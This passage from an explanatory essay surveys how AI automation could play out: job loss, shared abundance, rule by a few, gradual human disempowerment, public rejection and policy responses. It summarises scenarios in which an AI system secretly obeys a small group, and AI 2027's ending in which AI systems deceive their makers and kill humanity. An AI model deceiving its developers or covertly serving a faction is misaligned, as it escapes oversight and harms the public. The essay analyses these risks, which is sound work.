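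Remote work and AI may both help explain the fall in junior hiring. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, but remote work also broke junior jobs into standard digital tasks that a machine could later take over. If so, removing the effect of remote work from the data could hide some of the effect of AI.

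### Shared abundance or abrupt job loss

Automation could bring shared abundance if one system learned many trades cheaply and people had a claim on its earnings before their wages fell. People on low pay would gain most relative to what they have now. Owners would pay more tax but would probably still be far richer. People whose income and standing came from a scarce skill, such as surgeons, could lose both. There would be little coercion as long as everyone received the money without conditions. If officials could stop payments to their critics, people with no other income would have to obey.

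Without such a claim, the same technology could cause sudden job losses. The danger is greatest if many occupations shrink at once, because a laid-off driver can't move to a warehouse that is laying off packers. Owners would gain, as would customers who still have an income, but workers would lose, along with the shops and landlords that depended on them. Workers with rent to pay may accept almost any terms, even if nobody threatens them.

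Korinek and Suh's scenario in which wages eventually recover would still be harsh to live through. A driver who lost his job at 50, in the scenario's third year, would be 56 when wages began to rise. By then he might have sold his house, and the new jobs might go to younger people. Korinek and Suh's results for workers with different skills are even more worrying, because a shrinking group of stars earns ever more while most workers' labour loses its value.

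### Rule by a few

A few owners or officials could take control if one AI system became far more capable than the others, did both civilian and military work, and secretly obeyed them. These rulers and their supporters would gain, while everyone else would lose the power to refuse their demands. Direct threats would play a larger part than in any other outcome. People might live well under generous rulers but still have no way to remove them.

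### A gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that could happen without a human plot or an AI rebellion. Like Drago and Laine, they expect institutions to serve people less well once AI can do people's jobs. They apply the argument to culture as well as to companies and governments, since culture has so far needed people to make and enjoy it. As institutions come to need people less, people also lose the power to correct them.

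Suppose a care company lets AI choose its suppliers because competitors that do so have lower costs. The ministry regulating the company then lets AI draft the rules because no official can read all the records. Families ask AI which party would improve care. Each decision may be sensible, and anyone who refused to delegate would fall behind. After 20 years, perhaps nobody involved could explain how the system treats residents or change it without causing a breakdown.

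Most people would gain from the early steps, but eventually even executives and ministers could lose out. Each decision would involve little coercion, because competition would drive most of the change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that getting each AI system to do what its developer wants would not prevent this, since a company's AI would then serve the company. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They think it could even end in human extinction, because people need land, energy and food that a machine economy might put to other uses.

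*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI need not mean losing control. Human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that truly served people's interests might do better in every respect. Refusing its help could be a grave mistake. This is a strong objection to treating all delegation as a loss. But much depends on whether people can take the decision back, just as hiring a good lawyer gives a client more control over her affairs only while she can dismiss him.

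The same post argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. By the time a coup is visible, it may be too late to stop, but people could watch a slow loss of influence, understand it better than anyone can now, and use powerful AI to help correct it. This is a reason to work on coups first, but it is less reassuring about the final result, because governments can fail to stop slow, visible problems when powerful groups profit from them, as climate change shows.

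Other critics say people could keep their influence by owning shares and taxing AI companies. This would help as long as courts and legislatures enforced the rights of owners and voters, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to become less responsive. Critics also point out that wealth and power were concentrating long before AI. Some accept that human influence could shrink but doubt that industry would destroy the conditions people need to live unless AI systems themselves sought power.

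*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts in which people gradually lose influence assume AI keeps improving without interruption. Interruptions have already happened. China stopped robotaxi companies from expanding after Baidu's cars failed in Wuhan, then let them resume within months. Longer pauses could give people time to rebuild human alternatives, but companies would have little reason to train new staff if everyone expected the pause to end.

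### Public rejection and withdrawal

Rejection could begin with a failure that affected many machines at once, or with years of job losses in which the public saw no benefit. Young people may be especially receptive to it. *AI Needs to Help Young Workers*, an opinion column (Khurana, 2026), cites a Pew survey in which 48 per cent of American adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those over 50. But people often use products they distrust, so a negative opinion of AI in general may not lead them to refuse a taxi ride.

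Withdrawing the machines would benefit drivers, carers and others who would otherwise have lost work. Disabled people who had come to rely on automated cars would lose their independence, and more people would die on the roads if human drivers were less safe than automated ones. A government that banned the machines would be coercing everyone who wanted to keep them.

Some countries might reject the machines while others accept them. A country could ban care robots at modest cost, because residents rarely go abroad for personal care. A ban on warehouse robots would be harder to sustain, since goods from automated warehouses elsewhere could undercut domestic suppliers.

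### What published scenarios assume about robots

Most written scenarios do not depend on a fleet of machines that learns from use. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company updates its system's weights every day, but mainly on data that earlier versions produced. Copies of the AI do research inside data centres until they surpass human experts. Mass production of robots begins only after that, when AI planners convert car factories, which eventually make about a million robots a month. That rate would be about 240 times the humanoid output Counterpoint expects for 2026.

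*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI systems deceive their makers and, once robots can run the economy, kill humanity. In the other, the developers slow down, and most people become prosperous while a small committee holds enormous power. A society could therefore solve the problem of lost wages and still leave power concentrated in a few people.

Patel's scenario runs in the opposite order, because widespread work makes the AI so capable. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies need only computers, though their owners might later build robots. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that each new use takes years of testing and reorganisation. Korinek and Suh treat the speed of automation as an input to their model, so they work out the consequences of each speed without predicting which one will occur.

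These assumptions imply different early signs. If Patel is right, a company with large robot fleets in several trades should pull ahead of laboratories that have none. If *AI 2027* is closer to right, a company with no robots could become dominant, and it would affect office jobs first. Care homes might then change little for years, until factories could build capable robots and many arrived at once.

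### Which outcomes people could reverse

Slow spread of the machines is fairly easy to reverse while experienced workers and competing suppliers remain. A society that has rejected the machines can also reverse that decision, but it cannot undo the deaths and missed treatment in the meantime. Money can repair some of the damage from abrupt job loss, but it cannot restore the first ten years of a career to someone who lost them.

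Widely shared abundance could slip back into hardship if payments depended on leaders who no longer needed popular support. Rule by a few would be much harder to end once machines replaced the soldiers and workers whose refusal has stopped past coups. If people lost influence gradually, they could reverse almost any single step at first, but each step would become harder to undo as other institutions came to depend on it. A council that let AI plan its bus routes could hire a human planner again within weeks, but this would be much harder if its hospitals, schools and taxis all set their timetables by the AI's decisions.

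### Policies that change the odds

Wider ownership would give people an income that rises as wages fall. In the country of 100 people, a public fund that owned a tenth of the capital and paid everyone an equal share of its earnings would pay out as much as the 10 per cent tax. The government would pay less for the shares if it bought them before investors expected a boom. A fund may be harder to abolish than a tax, although a determined government could raid it. Neither the fund nor the tax would stop a coup, because even owning shares in a company does not give people command of its machines.

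Income support works faster, since a government can pay people without first acquiring anything. It would help most with abrupt job loss. It would also let people turn down bad jobs, which would reduce the pressure employers can exert. It would do less to prevent a loss of political influence, because people who live on payments depend on whoever controls the payments.

Slower licensing would give workers and investment time to adjust. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation on the way to AGI could bring workers significant gains, though society would give up a growing share of output. They also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages rising. A society could also reserve parts of care work, but somebody would have to pay the higher cost.

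Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth for long. Because the economic and military rewards of AI would be so large, they expect control to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, where people smuggled out industrial machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s despite export bans. This argument is weaker for a local taxi licence, because a city can see every car on its streets and cars abroad cannot serve its passengers.

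Of the four policies, having competing suppliers protects best against rule by a few, and it makes it harder to cut off a customer. But competition pushes companies to automate faster and delegate more decisions to AI, so it could increase the risks of abrupt job loss and of people gradually losing influence. To limit both dangers, a government could require several suppliers and set minimum human staffing, so that no company gained an advantage by being the first to dismiss everyone.

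Korinek concludes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that policy needs to adapt as events unfold, because the possible paths differ so much. A legislature could write some of that flexibility into law by linking payments to the share of national income that goes to wages. In the invented country, the tax on capital income could rise by one percentage point for each point the wage share fell below 66 percent, up to some limit, with the proceeds divided equally. The formula would sometimes pay out for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in oil prices that lowered the wage share. The money would still reach people sooner than if parliament waited for economists to agree on why the share had fallen.
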